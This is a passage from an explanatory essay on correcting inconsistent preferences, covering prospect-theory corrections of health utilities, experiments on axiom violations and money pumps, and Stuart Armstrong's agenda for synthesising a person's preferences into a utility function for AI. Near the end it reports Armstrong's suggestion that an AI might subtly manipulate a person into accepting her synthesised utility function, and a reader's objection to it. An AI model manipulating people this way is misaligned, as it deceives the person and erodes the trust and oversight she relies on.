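In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) turned this explanation into a formula. The formula relies on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of how people actually choose between gambles. In that model, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, multiply losses by a factor λ, and replace probabilities with weights, w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses.

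Let U be the utility of the sure outcome, and suppose it is also the reference point. The gamble offers a gain of 1 − U with probability p and a loss of U with probability 1 − p, so its value is

U + w⁺(p) × (1 − U) − λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U.

The person is indifferent, so this equals U, the value of the sure outcome. The gain and loss terms must therefore cancel:

w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U.

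Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)).

If λ is 1 and the weights equal the probabilities, the formula gives U = p, as in expected utility.

For certainty equivalents with death as the reference point, the sure outcome is worth U and the gamble is worth w⁺(p), so U = w⁺(p). Loss aversion has no effect because no outcome is a loss. If the person instead takes the best outcome as her reference point, every other outcome is a loss, the loss-aversion coefficient λ cancels, and U = 1 − w⁻(1 − p).

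To use the formulas, the analyst needs numbers for the weights and for λ. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed the weighting function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and estimated λ at 2.25. The function exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. With these values, the corrections are:

| Probability in the question or answer | Corrected utility, probability equivalence | Corrected utility, certainty equivalence |
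|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Most of the drop from 0.50 to 0.29 comes from correcting for loss aversion, which alone would give 0.31. The correction is proportionally largest for mild conditions. A patient who would accept at most a 1% risk of death to be cured appears to lose 0.01 of full health to her illness, but the corrected estimate is 0.09.

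The corrected utility also depends on the reference point. For a certainty equivalent at even odds, it is 0.42 if people compare outcomes with death, but 0.55 if they compare them with the best outcome.

The procedure removes only contradictions that prospect theory can explain. For instance, it can remove the contradiction in the Allais pattern, but not the cycles in the four-option example, which would remain even if the analyst divided every strength by 2.25.

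### Testing it on years of life

In their experiment, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker used all three methods, with years of life as outcomes. The analysis covered 48 people, some of whom answered the certainty-equivalence questions first and others the probability-equivalence questions. The certainty-equivalence gambles offered 40 years or death at five probabilities from 0.10 to 0.90. Interpolating between the participants' median answers gives these utilities:

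| Method | 8 years | 12 years | 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability equivalence, uncorrected | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Certainty equivalence, uncorrected | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Probability equivalence, corrected | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Certainty equivalence, corrected | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

Before correction, the two methods differ by up to 0.26. After correction, they differ by at most 0.04, and neither method is always higher. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker report that their proposal removed the discrepancies between the methods.

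Agreement alone would be weak evidence, since adjusting one method's utilities to match the other's would also produce it. The tradeoff answers provide a further check, because their medians put the utility of 8 years halfway between those of 0 and 23 years. The corrected figures fit this closely (0.30 is half of 0.60, and 0.29 is nearly half of 0.61), while the uncorrected ones miss it in opposite directions. The result is impressive because the parameters came from earlier research with money, not from these participants.

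### Later tests in health

Health economists care whether the correction works elsewhere because they compare treatments using quality-adjusted life years, which they calculate by multiplying the utility of a health state by the years a patient spends in it. Pinto-Prades and Abellan-Perpiñan found in 2005 that the utility of one state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the method. Curing it for ten years would then be worth between 2 and 5.2 quality-adjusted life years.

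Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, ran a more demanding test. They paid 65 economics students at the University of Murcia to value two states of ill health, using a different method in each of five sessions held at least a week apart. In three methods, the students compared a sure outcome with a gamble. In the other two, they compared gambles with each other, judging what would be as good as a 35% chance of living in the ill state and a 65% chance of death. The students answered with either a probability or a number of years in full health.

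The milder state involved moderate pain and anxiety and some problems with walking and self-care. For 24 years in that state, the median answers imply these utilities, if people value each year of life equally:

| What the person states | Median answer | Expected utility | Tversky–Kahneman correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, against a sure outcome | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Sure years in the ill state | 27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
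| Healthy years in the gamble, against a sure outcome | 28 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Probability, against another gamble | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Healthy years, against another gamble | 11 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The correction brings the utilities from four of the five methods close together but moves those from the fifth far from the rest. Most answers in the fifth method were probabilities between 0.10 and 0.20, which Tversky and Kahneman's function overweights considerably, but these students apparently overweighted them much less.

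The study made 60 comparisons between pairs of methods across both states and three durations. Under expected utility, 44 showed a significant difference at the 1% level. That number fell to 33 with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and to 15 with the sample's own median parameters. Some of the last improvement was inevitable, because the sample's parameters were medians of the values that brought each student's five utilities closest together. The typical fitted values implied less loss aversion and milder probability weighting than Tversky and Kahneman's parameters.

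Oliver (2003), in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, tested the correction within a single method. Suppose someone equates 10 years of life with a gamble that gives a 75% chance of 40 years and otherwise death, and equates 20 years with the same gamble at a 90% chance. If the worst outcome is 10 years instead of death, she should equate 20 years with a 60% chance of 40, because 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.90. Earlier studies had found that people usually demand more than 60%, which makes the 20 years look more valuable.

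Oliver asked 30 people recruited through the London School of Economics ten such questions, and compared seven pairs of values that should have been equal:

| Correction | Significant differences out of seven |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Probability weights only, within expected utility | 5 |
| Full prospect theory | 3 |
| Prospect theory without loss aversion | 5 |
| Loss aversion only | 1 |
| Loss aversion, with weights only for probabilities up to 0.1 or from 0.9 | 6 |

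The full correction was no better than leaving the answers uncorrected. Correcting only for loss aversion helped, and Oliver suggests that the weighting function, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated from choices about money, may not apply to years of life. With only 30 respondents, a test can easily miss a real difference, so a single significant result doesn't show that the loss-aversion formula is right. But the two later studies both suggest that correcting for loss aversion is useful, while the standard probability weights may do harm.

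Other elicitation methods have similar faults. In the time trade-off, people say how many years in full health are as good as a longer time in poor health, so it involves no gambles. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Abellan-Perpiñan (2003), in *A consistency test of the time trade-off*, still found inconsistencies in the direction that loss aversion predicts, though they disappeared for longer durations. In the Murcia experiment, the two methods that compared gambles with each other agreed under expected utility, as long as each year of life had equal value. But Oliver (2005), in *Testing the internal consistency of the lottery equivalents method using health outcomes*, found that a method of this kind is also somewhat inconsistent.

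### Average parameters and individual people

Tversky and Kahneman's estimates came from 25 people. Applying them to a particular patient assumes that she weighs losses and probabilities as the typical member of that group did. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, note that researchers often assume parameters from earlier studies instead of estimating them.

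In the 2001 experiment, the stated probability that made the gamble as good as 10 years ranged from 0.15 to 0.95 across participants. The formula gives everyone who states 0.60 a utility of 0.35, so it doesn't distinguish high answers that reflect strong loss aversion from those that reflect a real belief that the first 10 years matter most.

The correction can even introduce a contradiction. One participant equated 10 years with a 25% chance of 40 years under both methods, as expected utility requires. The correction changes this utility from 0.25 to 0.17 under one method and 0.29 under the other.

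In the Murcia experiment, the students' loss-aversion estimates were typically about 2, with an interquartile range averaging about 1.5. Bleichrodt and colleagues also compared four sets of assumptions for each student: two versions of expected utility, prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, and prospect theory with the sample's own median parameters. Depending on the health state and duration, the sample's medians fitted best for 41% to 80% of students, and Tversky and Kahneman's parameters for 2% to 16%. For the milder state and the shortest duration, the two versions of expected utility together fitted best for just over half of the students.

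Average parameters are therefore easier to defend when estimating a population's average utilities than when deciding for one patient. For individuals, Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend using several methods and checking which theory best fits the pattern of each person's answers. They also warn that there is no gold standard for utility, so a theory may make the methods agree without capturing a person's true preferences.

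### Is there a true preference to recover?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that people have the true preferences such corrections assume. "Preference purification", a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, means treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. They count Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's correction as an econometric version of this, since it removes loss aversion and probability weighting as distortions, leaving an agent who maximises expected utility. In their view, this approach represents a human being as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell.

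They object that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be coherent. On the view they criticize, psychology explains departures from rational choice, but rational choices need no explanation. They also argue that perfect reasoning might not remove the inconsistencies. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. If nothing Joe cares about determines whether cake or fruit is better, SuperReasoner makes no error by also taking whatever is at the front. If a rational agent had to have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and there would be no reason to call it Joe's.

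The objection is most troubling for loss aversion. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who already had a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which value is mistaken. The correction settles such questions by setting λ to 1. A patient might reply that losing years she expects to live really is worse for her than failing to gain extra ones. If she would still think so after reflection, the formula removes part of what she values.

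Hausman replied to the critique by separating three claims in it: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should help people to choose instead of satisfying purified preferences on their behalf. He also distinguished his position from the behavioural economists'. He regards a preference as a judgement about which option is better, all things considered. Such judgements can be mistaken, and they are evidence about a person's welfare, not what her welfare consists of. On this view, a correction is worthwhile if it improves the evidence, even if no hidden utility function exists. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'*, their response to him, that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. But in their earlier paper they point out that he doesn't claim sound reasoning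 will always rank every pair of options. Where it doesn't rank a pair, an answer that changes with the question need not be a mistake.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An analyst can ask what would make a person's attitudes coherent without supposing that a flawless reasoner inside her has already worked it out. But incoherent attitudes can usually be made coherent in more than one way, so the problem of choosing among them remains. Someone whose answers give 12 years a utility of 0.64 by one method and 0.50 by another could settle on either number, or on the lower one given by the formula.

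Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker defend the correction on more practical grounds. They would prefer to discuss the inconsistencies with the client, and propose the formula for when this is impossible. Infante and colleagues illustrate this with a physician who must treat an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. Leaving those answers uncorrected also requires an assumption about how the patient answered, because it amounts to using the same formula with λ = 1 and undistorted probabilities. The experiments contradict that assumption for most groups. Using the uncorrected answers also treats the patient as having an expected-utility function, so the objection to the inner rational agent applies just as much.

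This is a good reason not to treat the uncorrected utilities as the default, but it doesn't show that the standard parameters are right for this patient. Bleichrodt and colleagues advise analysts whose methods give different utilities to check first whether the difference changes the recommendation. If the physician would choose the same treatment with a utility of 0.40 as with 0.68, she doesn't need to decide which is the patient's own.

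## What happens when people resolve their own contradictions

An analyst who can consult the client can show her the choices that conflict, explain which principle they break, and let her revise the choices or reject the principle. She may end up with consistent choices, abandon the principle, or still have the same contradiction. The advantage over other repairs, such as correcting her answers with a formula, is that she decides what to give up.

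The statistician Leonard Savage resolved a contradiction in his own preferences. When he first saw the Allais lotteries, he had the usual preferences, L1 over L2 and L4 over L3. He then laid the lotteries out as numbered tickets, saw that tickets 12–100 made no difference to either choice, and switched to L3. He wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". Whether other people would do the same is an empirical question.

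### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make hypothetical Allais-type choices, then gave them written arguments about those choices and Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, which is related to independence, people should ignore any event in which both options pay the same. Few participants changed their minds.

The sample was tiny and no money was at stake, but a larger experiment had the same result. In *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, Humphrey and Kruse (2024) paid 147 people according to their choices. Each participant read arguments for the opposite behaviour and then chose again, and violations of the principle persisted. People who had obeyed the principle also read arguments against their choices, so a wish to please the experimenter would have pushed both groups to switch.

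Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used a gentler method in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. Their survey asked about hypothetical retirement investments and presented the same decisions in different ways, for example as a single lottery and as a lottery in stages. They then showed respondents their inconsistent answers, broken down into steps small enough to be self-evident, without stating any axiom. On average, respondents revised their answers towards what expected utility requires. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Allais experiments, because someone who sees that two descriptions fit the same investment has little reason to rank them differently, whereas L1 and L3 are different lotteries.

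### Choosing axioms as well as lotteries

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which principles they wanted to follow before showing them any conflict with their own choices. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, read each axiom as a rule about coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. They could let the rule choose for them or choose themselves. With transitivity, for instance, a participant who chose A over B and B over C would automatically receive A instead of C. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices, and could change either, both or neither. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

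Besides transitivity and independence, the experiment covered four other axioms:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: an option chosen from three is also chosen from any two of them that include it.
- Stochastic dominance: choose the lottery that gives the better chance of reaching every prize level.
- Branch independence: changing a payoff that two lotteries share doesn't change the choice between them.
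- Consistency: make the same choice every time.

Participants selected the axioms about 85% of the time, but those who selected an axiom broke it as often as those who didn't. The table shows how they resolved the conflicts. It leaves out the cases, up to 12% in a row, where they changed both the rule and the lotteries, or changed the lotteries but still broke the axiom:

| Axiom | Conflicts | Left both unchanged | Gave up the axiom | Changed the lotteries to fit |
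|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| All six | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a lottery choice as a mistake if the person changes it to fit the axiom. By this standard, just under half of the violations were mistakes. Over a third of the conflicts remained unresolved, so the procedure often fails to produce coherent preferences. Fatigue may explain some of the unresolved conflicts. In a version where participants paid $1 to make a choice themselves instead of using the rule, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

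### Conviction or deference

People might follow an axiom just because an experimenter showed it to them. To test this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule to choose C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Participants selected these opposite rules only about 10% of the time. When their lottery choices conflicted with one they had selected, they gave up the rule in 35% of cases and changed their choices to fit it in 20%.

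The evidence is much weaker for independence on its own. In a follow-up with 500 people online, 75% selected independence and 25% selected its opposite. When people's lottery choices conflicted with independence, they changed them to fit it in 31% of cases. The rate was the same for choices that conflicted with the opposite rule. The people who selected the opposite rule tended to understand the task less well, so the groups aren't fully comparable. Still, the result gives no sign that people who saw a conflict were more willing to revise their choices to fit independence than to fit its opposite.

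Participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection changed their lotteries to follow the independence axiom about twice as often as they gave it up (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often. People who gave up the axiom also took longer to make their first click (41 seconds against 28). These are only correlations, but they make it harder to attribute agreement with the axiom to better thinking.

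Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, accounting for the many decisions each person had made. They found that participants selected every axiom significantly more often than its opposite. But irrelevant alternatives and transitivity were the only axioms for which participants were significantly more likely to change their lotteries to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine's own experiment with 451 people confirmed both results for irrelevant alternatives, with smaller effects. For some other axioms, there was too little laboratory data on changed lotteries to make the second comparison. For example, participants resolved 79% of conflicts with the consistency axiom by changing their lotteries, but there were only seven conflicts with its opposite.

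The opposite rules may also have affected the answers they were meant to check, because an ordinary axiom looks sensible next to an absurd one. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, therefore dropped the opposite rules. They tested four axioms on 237 people in Bonn, calling the axioms "choice assistants", and let participants review together all the choices an axiom applied to, including those that didn't break it. They also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the axioms. In one pair, the first lottery had the better overall odds, but there was a 20% chance that it would pay nothing while the second paid €30, so someone who wanted to avoid regret might choose the second.

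Participants selected stochastic dominance 83% of the time, transitivity 68%, and branch independence only 40%, compared with 82% for branch independence in Ohio. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if she ended up doing neither. Of the 240 cases that fit either definition, about 70% were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except stochastic dominance, where the two were about equally common.

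This measure probably overstates how many violations are deliberate. A participant who at the start preferred to make her own choices, then broke the axiom and changed nothing, counts as an intentional violator even if she was only tired or inattentive. Nielsen and Rehbeck's measure probably understates deliberate violations, because it includes only people who had selected the axiom in the first place. The experiments also used different lotteries. People may break transitivity by accident when comparing ordinary gambles and on purpose when regret is salient, so neither experiment gives a general rate of mistakes.

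Other researchers let people reconsider their earlier choices without mentioning any axioms. According to Herweg and colleagues, such studies generally find that reconsideration makes choices more consistent with expected utility. This suggests that deference to a stated rule doesn't fully explain why people become more consistent. But when people reconsider without a stated principle, researchers can't tell which of the two choices they regard as the error.

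### Losing money to a trader

A trader can also take money from people whose preferences contradict each other. Economists have tested this with preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery but put a higher price on another. For example, someone might choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 30% chance of $35, but value the first at $8 and the second at $10. A trader sells her the second lottery for $10, swaps it for the first, which she prefers, and buys that back for $8. She is left with no lottery and $2 less than she started with.

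In 1985 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien reported that such trading made the reversals smaller in money terms but not less frequent. In 1990, however, Ruey-Ling Chu and Yun-Peng Chu found that most reversals disappeared after a few rounds of exploitation. In 2003 Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren had a trader exploit people's reversals over money lotteries while the same people made hypothetical choices about environmental lotteries, where nobody exploited them. Reversals became less common in the environmental choices too, mostly because people lowered their price for the riskier lottery. They rarely changed which lottery they chose.

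People therefore applied the lesson to new prizes, but they were still choosing between two lotteries and pricing them. This is weak evidence that someone who has learned to avoid preference reversals would also stop violating the independence axiom. A loss also doesn't show which preference was wrong. The person can eliminate the trader's profit by lowering one price, raising the other or changing her choice, and she can also protect herself by refusing to trade.

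### Why local corrections can fail

People usually correct one contradiction at a time, both in the laboratory and in the market. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants resolved each violation separately, and resolving one could create another that they never saw. For example, someone who had selected both an axiom and its opposite could satisfy the axiom only by violating its opposite. A series of sensible corrections may therefore leave the preferences as a whole no more coherent.

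In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that it prefers oranges when it compares them directly with pears, but that its other preferences rank pears above oranges. It compromises by treating the two as equal. Its preferences still form a cycle, because it now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples.

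Grace calls the new preferences exactly as incoherent as the old ones, though they are slightly better by one measure. If the agent pays a penny for each strict improvement, a trader now earns two pennies per round instead of three. Making the same compromise twice more would remove the cycle and make the agent coherent, but only by leaving it indifferent among all four fruits.

A correction can also create a new cycle. Suppose the agent in the four-option example looks only at the cycle A over B over D over A. Reversing D over A removes all three cycles in her preferences. Reversing A over B leaves one. Reversing B over D removes that cycle but creates another, B over C over D over B, so she still has three. She can't tell from the original cycle alone which reversal will work best, because that depends on how C compares with the other options.

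Grace uses the fruit example to question whether pressure towards coherence would reliably turn AI systems into utility maximisers. She thinks such unhelpful corrections are probably rarer than helpful ones, and isn't sure the example is a good model of how an incoherent system would change. Local correction can succeed. If the agent in the four-option example always reverses the weakest comparison in the cycle she is looking at, she reverses A over B and then A over C. This gives the ordering B, C, D, A, as the weighted rule does.

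*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* examines minimal editing and HodgeRank, which both use all the comparisons at once and return an ordering, so neither can leave a cycle behind. The same is true of the swaps index for records of choices. In the graph of Grace's example, two opposite arrows represent the tie between bananas and oranges. Removing only the arrow from bananas to oranges breaks every cycle and leaves the ordering oranges, pears, apples, bananas. HodgeRank gives the same ordering if each strict preference has strength 1 and the tie has strength 0. Both procedures keep all three strict preferences and drop the tie, the only comparison that the agent relied on in its compromise but never reconsidered.

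The agent may not accept this repair, since she may be more confident that bananas and oranges are equally good than that pears are better than apples. An analyst could compute several complete orderings and let her choose between them, instead of asking her about one conflict at a time. In the four-option example, she could compare the orderings A, B, C, D and B, C, D, A and decide which preferences she would rather give up.

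## Synthesising and extrapolating a person's preferences

People can resolve their own contradictions only a few at a time and in situations that someone thinks to ask about. Some AI researchers want a utility function for a whole person, which a powerful system could use even in circumstances that nobody has faced. In 2019, Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda for building one from the preferences a person has now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky instead looks for the preferences people would have if they knew more and had thought for longer. Both approaches use information about a person's mind as well as her choices, because it is impossible to distinguish what she wants from her mistakes by looking at her choices alone.

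### One behaviour, opposite preferences

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and carelessness. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

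Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Take someone who always picks tea when offered tea or coffee:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea above coffee | Picks the drink she values more |
| Coffee above tea | Picks the drink she values less |
| Both equally | Picks tea regardless of value |

All three explanations predict the same choices, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. But a helper who accepts the first will bring her tea, which is the wrong drink every time if the second is true. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

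Favouring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The third explanation is close to this minimum because it adds almost nothing to the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of someone's values and biases needs a longer program, so a preference for simplicity favours the third explanation over the realistic one. Nor can this preference distinguish the realistic account from its opposite, which is about as simple because it only requires reversing the sign of the reward function and telling the planner to reverse it back.

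The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that makes the realistic account the shortest. Designing such a language would be of little use, because the designer would already need to know which account was realistic. But the possibility makes the argument only semi-formal, and it applies to languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable.

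The observer needs an assumption about how people make mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative" because observation alone can't supply it. The swaps index, for example, relies on people picking the better of two options more often than the worse one. If someone reliably picked the worse one, the index would return the reverse of her true ordering.

### Finding partial preferences

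Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that Armstrong's agenda leaves most of the inference to the AI system, but people have to supply the definitions and assumptions. The main assumption is that preferences exist inside people's mental models. In a partial preference, a person compares two situations that differ in one respect and ignores everything else, as in "I wish I was rich" or "I don't want to go down that alley, in case someone mugs me". Each partial preference is weighted by how strongly she feels. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these mental states as her preferences is a choice. That choice rules out the second explanation of the tea drinker if she imagines tea as the better drink.

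To read such a model, the system must identify which internal states stand for "I" or "rich". Armstrong proposes testing this empirically. If a state reliably predicts, in ordinary situations, whether the person has money, it can count as her concept of wealth. This test might require far better brain scanning than we have now. Until such scanning exists, he would use what people say as evidence when they are likely to be honest.

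Nobody has more than a few of these models in mind at once. The procedure therefore includes the preferences a person would express if asked a short hypothetical question, which Armstrong calls a one-step hypothetical. The question has to be short because a long description could create the preference it was supposed to reveal. Answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, get less weight.

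Machine learning then groups similar partial preferences and extends them to all possible situations. A fear of being mugged might become an aversion to violence and theft in general. A preference for "natural" products might become a preference for what the person associates with the word, such as health, tradition and a lack of pollution. If the person wants to date someone only because they wrongly believe it would make them happy and respected, the procedure records the desire for happiness and respect instead.

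This step may be the hardest. One reader pointed out that someone can value positive conscious experiences without having any idea how to tell which physical systems have them. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve this problem.

### Combining them

Armstrong's first method for combining partial preferences turned each one into a utility function, multiplied it by its weight and added up the results. In *Toy model piece 5*, he shows how this goes wrong with five comparisons of weight 1: A over B, A over C, B over C, B over D, and B over E. (These are not the options of the four-option example.) Each comparison adds half a point to the winner and takes half a point from the loser:

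| Option | First method | Revised method |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −0.67 |
| D | −0.5 | −1 |
| E | −0.5 | −1 |

The first method ties A with B, although the only direct comparison between them ranks A higher. They tie because the agent preferred B to D and E, which it never compared with A. If the agent also preferred B to another option F, B would rank above A. A's lead over C is also wrong. It would be 1 without their direct comparison, and including that comparison raises it to 2, even though the comparison also puts A ahead by 1.

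The revised method treats each partial preference as a statement about distance. If the agent prefers x to y with weight w, then x's utility should exceed y's by w. When each partial preference compares just two options, the method chooses the utilities U that minimise

Σ w × (w − (U(x) − U(y)))².

In the example, A now leads B by 2/3 and B leads C by 2/3. A therefore leads C by 4/3, a compromise between the lead of 1 from the direct comparison and the lead of 2 from adding the two smaller steps.

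This is HodgeRank's least-squares fit with the weight used twice, once as the size of the difference and once as the importance of fitting it accurately. Armstrong argues that size and importance generally go together in humans. But someone can be quite certain that one flat is slightly better than another, and this method would treat her judgement as unimportant. In the four-option example, using the weight twice leaves HodgeRank's ordering B, D, C, A unchanged but raises D's lead over A from 1 to about 3.3.

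When no chain of comparisons connects some options to others, Armstrong gives each connected group the same average utility. If the agent has said only that A beats C and B beats D, then A and B tie at 0.5, C and D tie at −0.5, and E, which it has compared with nothing, gets 0. When a commenter asked why the averages should be equal, Armstrong replied that no available information distinguishes the groups. This makes the rule a convenient default, but it still assigns definite rankings where the agent has expressed no preference.

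In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong shows how odd the results can be. A robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. It prefers that objects not move along the belt, because they eventually leave the room, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. The synthesis represents this indifference by giving the two situations equal average utility. As a result, an egg near the start of the belt gets a positive utility and an egg on the floor gets zero, even though the robot's only preference about eggs on the belt is that they not move along it.

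### Choosing a scale

Before adding preferences that cover many situations, the analyst must put them on a common scale, because rescaling one changes its influence on the sum. Armstrong suggests using the trade-offs in the person's own mental models where they exist, and a general rule otherwise. In *Toy model piece 2*, he uses the mean-max rule, which he says he chose "somewhat arbitrarily". It divides each utility function by the difference between its highest value and its average over all the worlds under consideration.

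His example is a world of 100 people, of whom 0 to 100 are smiling. One preference favours more smiles. The other disfavours every smile after the 94th, because it gets creepy when almost everyone smiles. Suppose each smile adds 2 points under the first preference, and each smile after the 94th subtracts 2 points under the second. The difference between the highest value and the average is 100 for the first preference but only about 0.42 for the second, because most worlds have too few smiles to be creepy. After scaling, each smile adds 0.02 under the first preference, and each smile after the 94th subtracts about 4.8 under the second.

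With equal weights, the best world has 94 smiles. The second preference prevails if its weight is more than about 0.4% of the first one's. That threshold would be 6% if the analyst divided by the difference between the highest and lowest values, and about 1.6% if the analyst kept mean-max but left out worlds with fewer than 50 smiles. So someone who finds universal smiling only faintly creepy could get either 94 smiles or 100, depending on the rule and which worlds the analyst includes.

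Reversing both preferences doesn't simply reverse the result. Suppose one preference is for fewer smiles and the other is for nearly universal smiling, which each smile after the 94th helps satisfy. With equal weights, the best world has no smiles, and the second preference needs almost twice the weight of the first to win. Mean-max gives much more influence to preferences that rule out a few worlds than to preferences that would accept only a few. Armstrong thinks this is desirable, because avoiding one bad world leaves more room for other preferences than insisting on one good world does. That is a sensible principle of compromise, but it doesn't come from the person whose preferences are being combined.

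### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. Armstrong calls these meta-preferences and uses them to adjust the weights of the preferences they concern. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes the calculation as starting with the highest level and updating the procedure before moving down to the next.

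The sorting robot has a meta-preference that only preferences involving the bins should matter. It is stronger than either of the robot's preferences about the belt, so it reduces both of their weights to zero, which removes the belt from the utility function. Another meta-preference, for treating eggs and cubes alike, brings their weights closer together but isn't strong enough to make them equal.

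Another kind of meta-preference is about the synthesis itself. The robot states some preferences more or less strongly depending on the wording, and it might want those preferences to count for less. Armstrong computes one utility function with this discount and one without, then averages them. The weights in the average depend on how strongly the robot holds the meta-preference compared with a default weight for the standard method. The designer has to choose that default because the robot's preferences don't determine it.

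Meta-preferences can also refer to themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is itself simple, so it could keep increasing its own weight. Armstrong prevents this by letting each meta-preference affect only those below it, but he has no general solution for preferences that can't be ordered this way. In the most practical case, people tend to reject values that others impose on them, so someone told by an AI system "this is what you really prefer" will probably disagree.

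Armstrong suggests involving the person in constructing her utility function. He also suggests that, if the function is safe enough, the AI might subtly manipulate her into accepting it. A reader objected that the person would trust the AI less if she discovered the manipulation. Manipulating her also fits badly with the rest of the procedure, which uses short questions to avoid creating preferences.

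### Adequate, not uniquely correct

Armstrong says the procedure constructs a utility function; he doesn't claim that it discovers one the person already has. He says that many steps could be done differently and that the result should be adequate rather than elegant. He wants a utility function mainly because he expects it to stay stable when an AI system modifies itself, whereas inconsistent preferences might drift.

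He hopes the arbitrary choices won't matter much because every reasonable version will avoid disasters. A strong preference against killing everyone is one of the inputs, so any sensible way of combining the inputs should rank that outcome very low. The argument is good when almost all of a person's preferences oppose an outcome, but it gives no reason to expect different versions to agree when her preferences conflict, as the job seeker's do over career and family.

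An adequate synthesis can still be morally bad, since a bigot's utility function will be bigoted. *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers excluding preferences for other people's suffering, but only at the later stage of combining different people's utility functions. In 2019 Armstrong estimated a somewhat more than 10% chance that his approach could lead to safe AI.

### What someone would want on reflection

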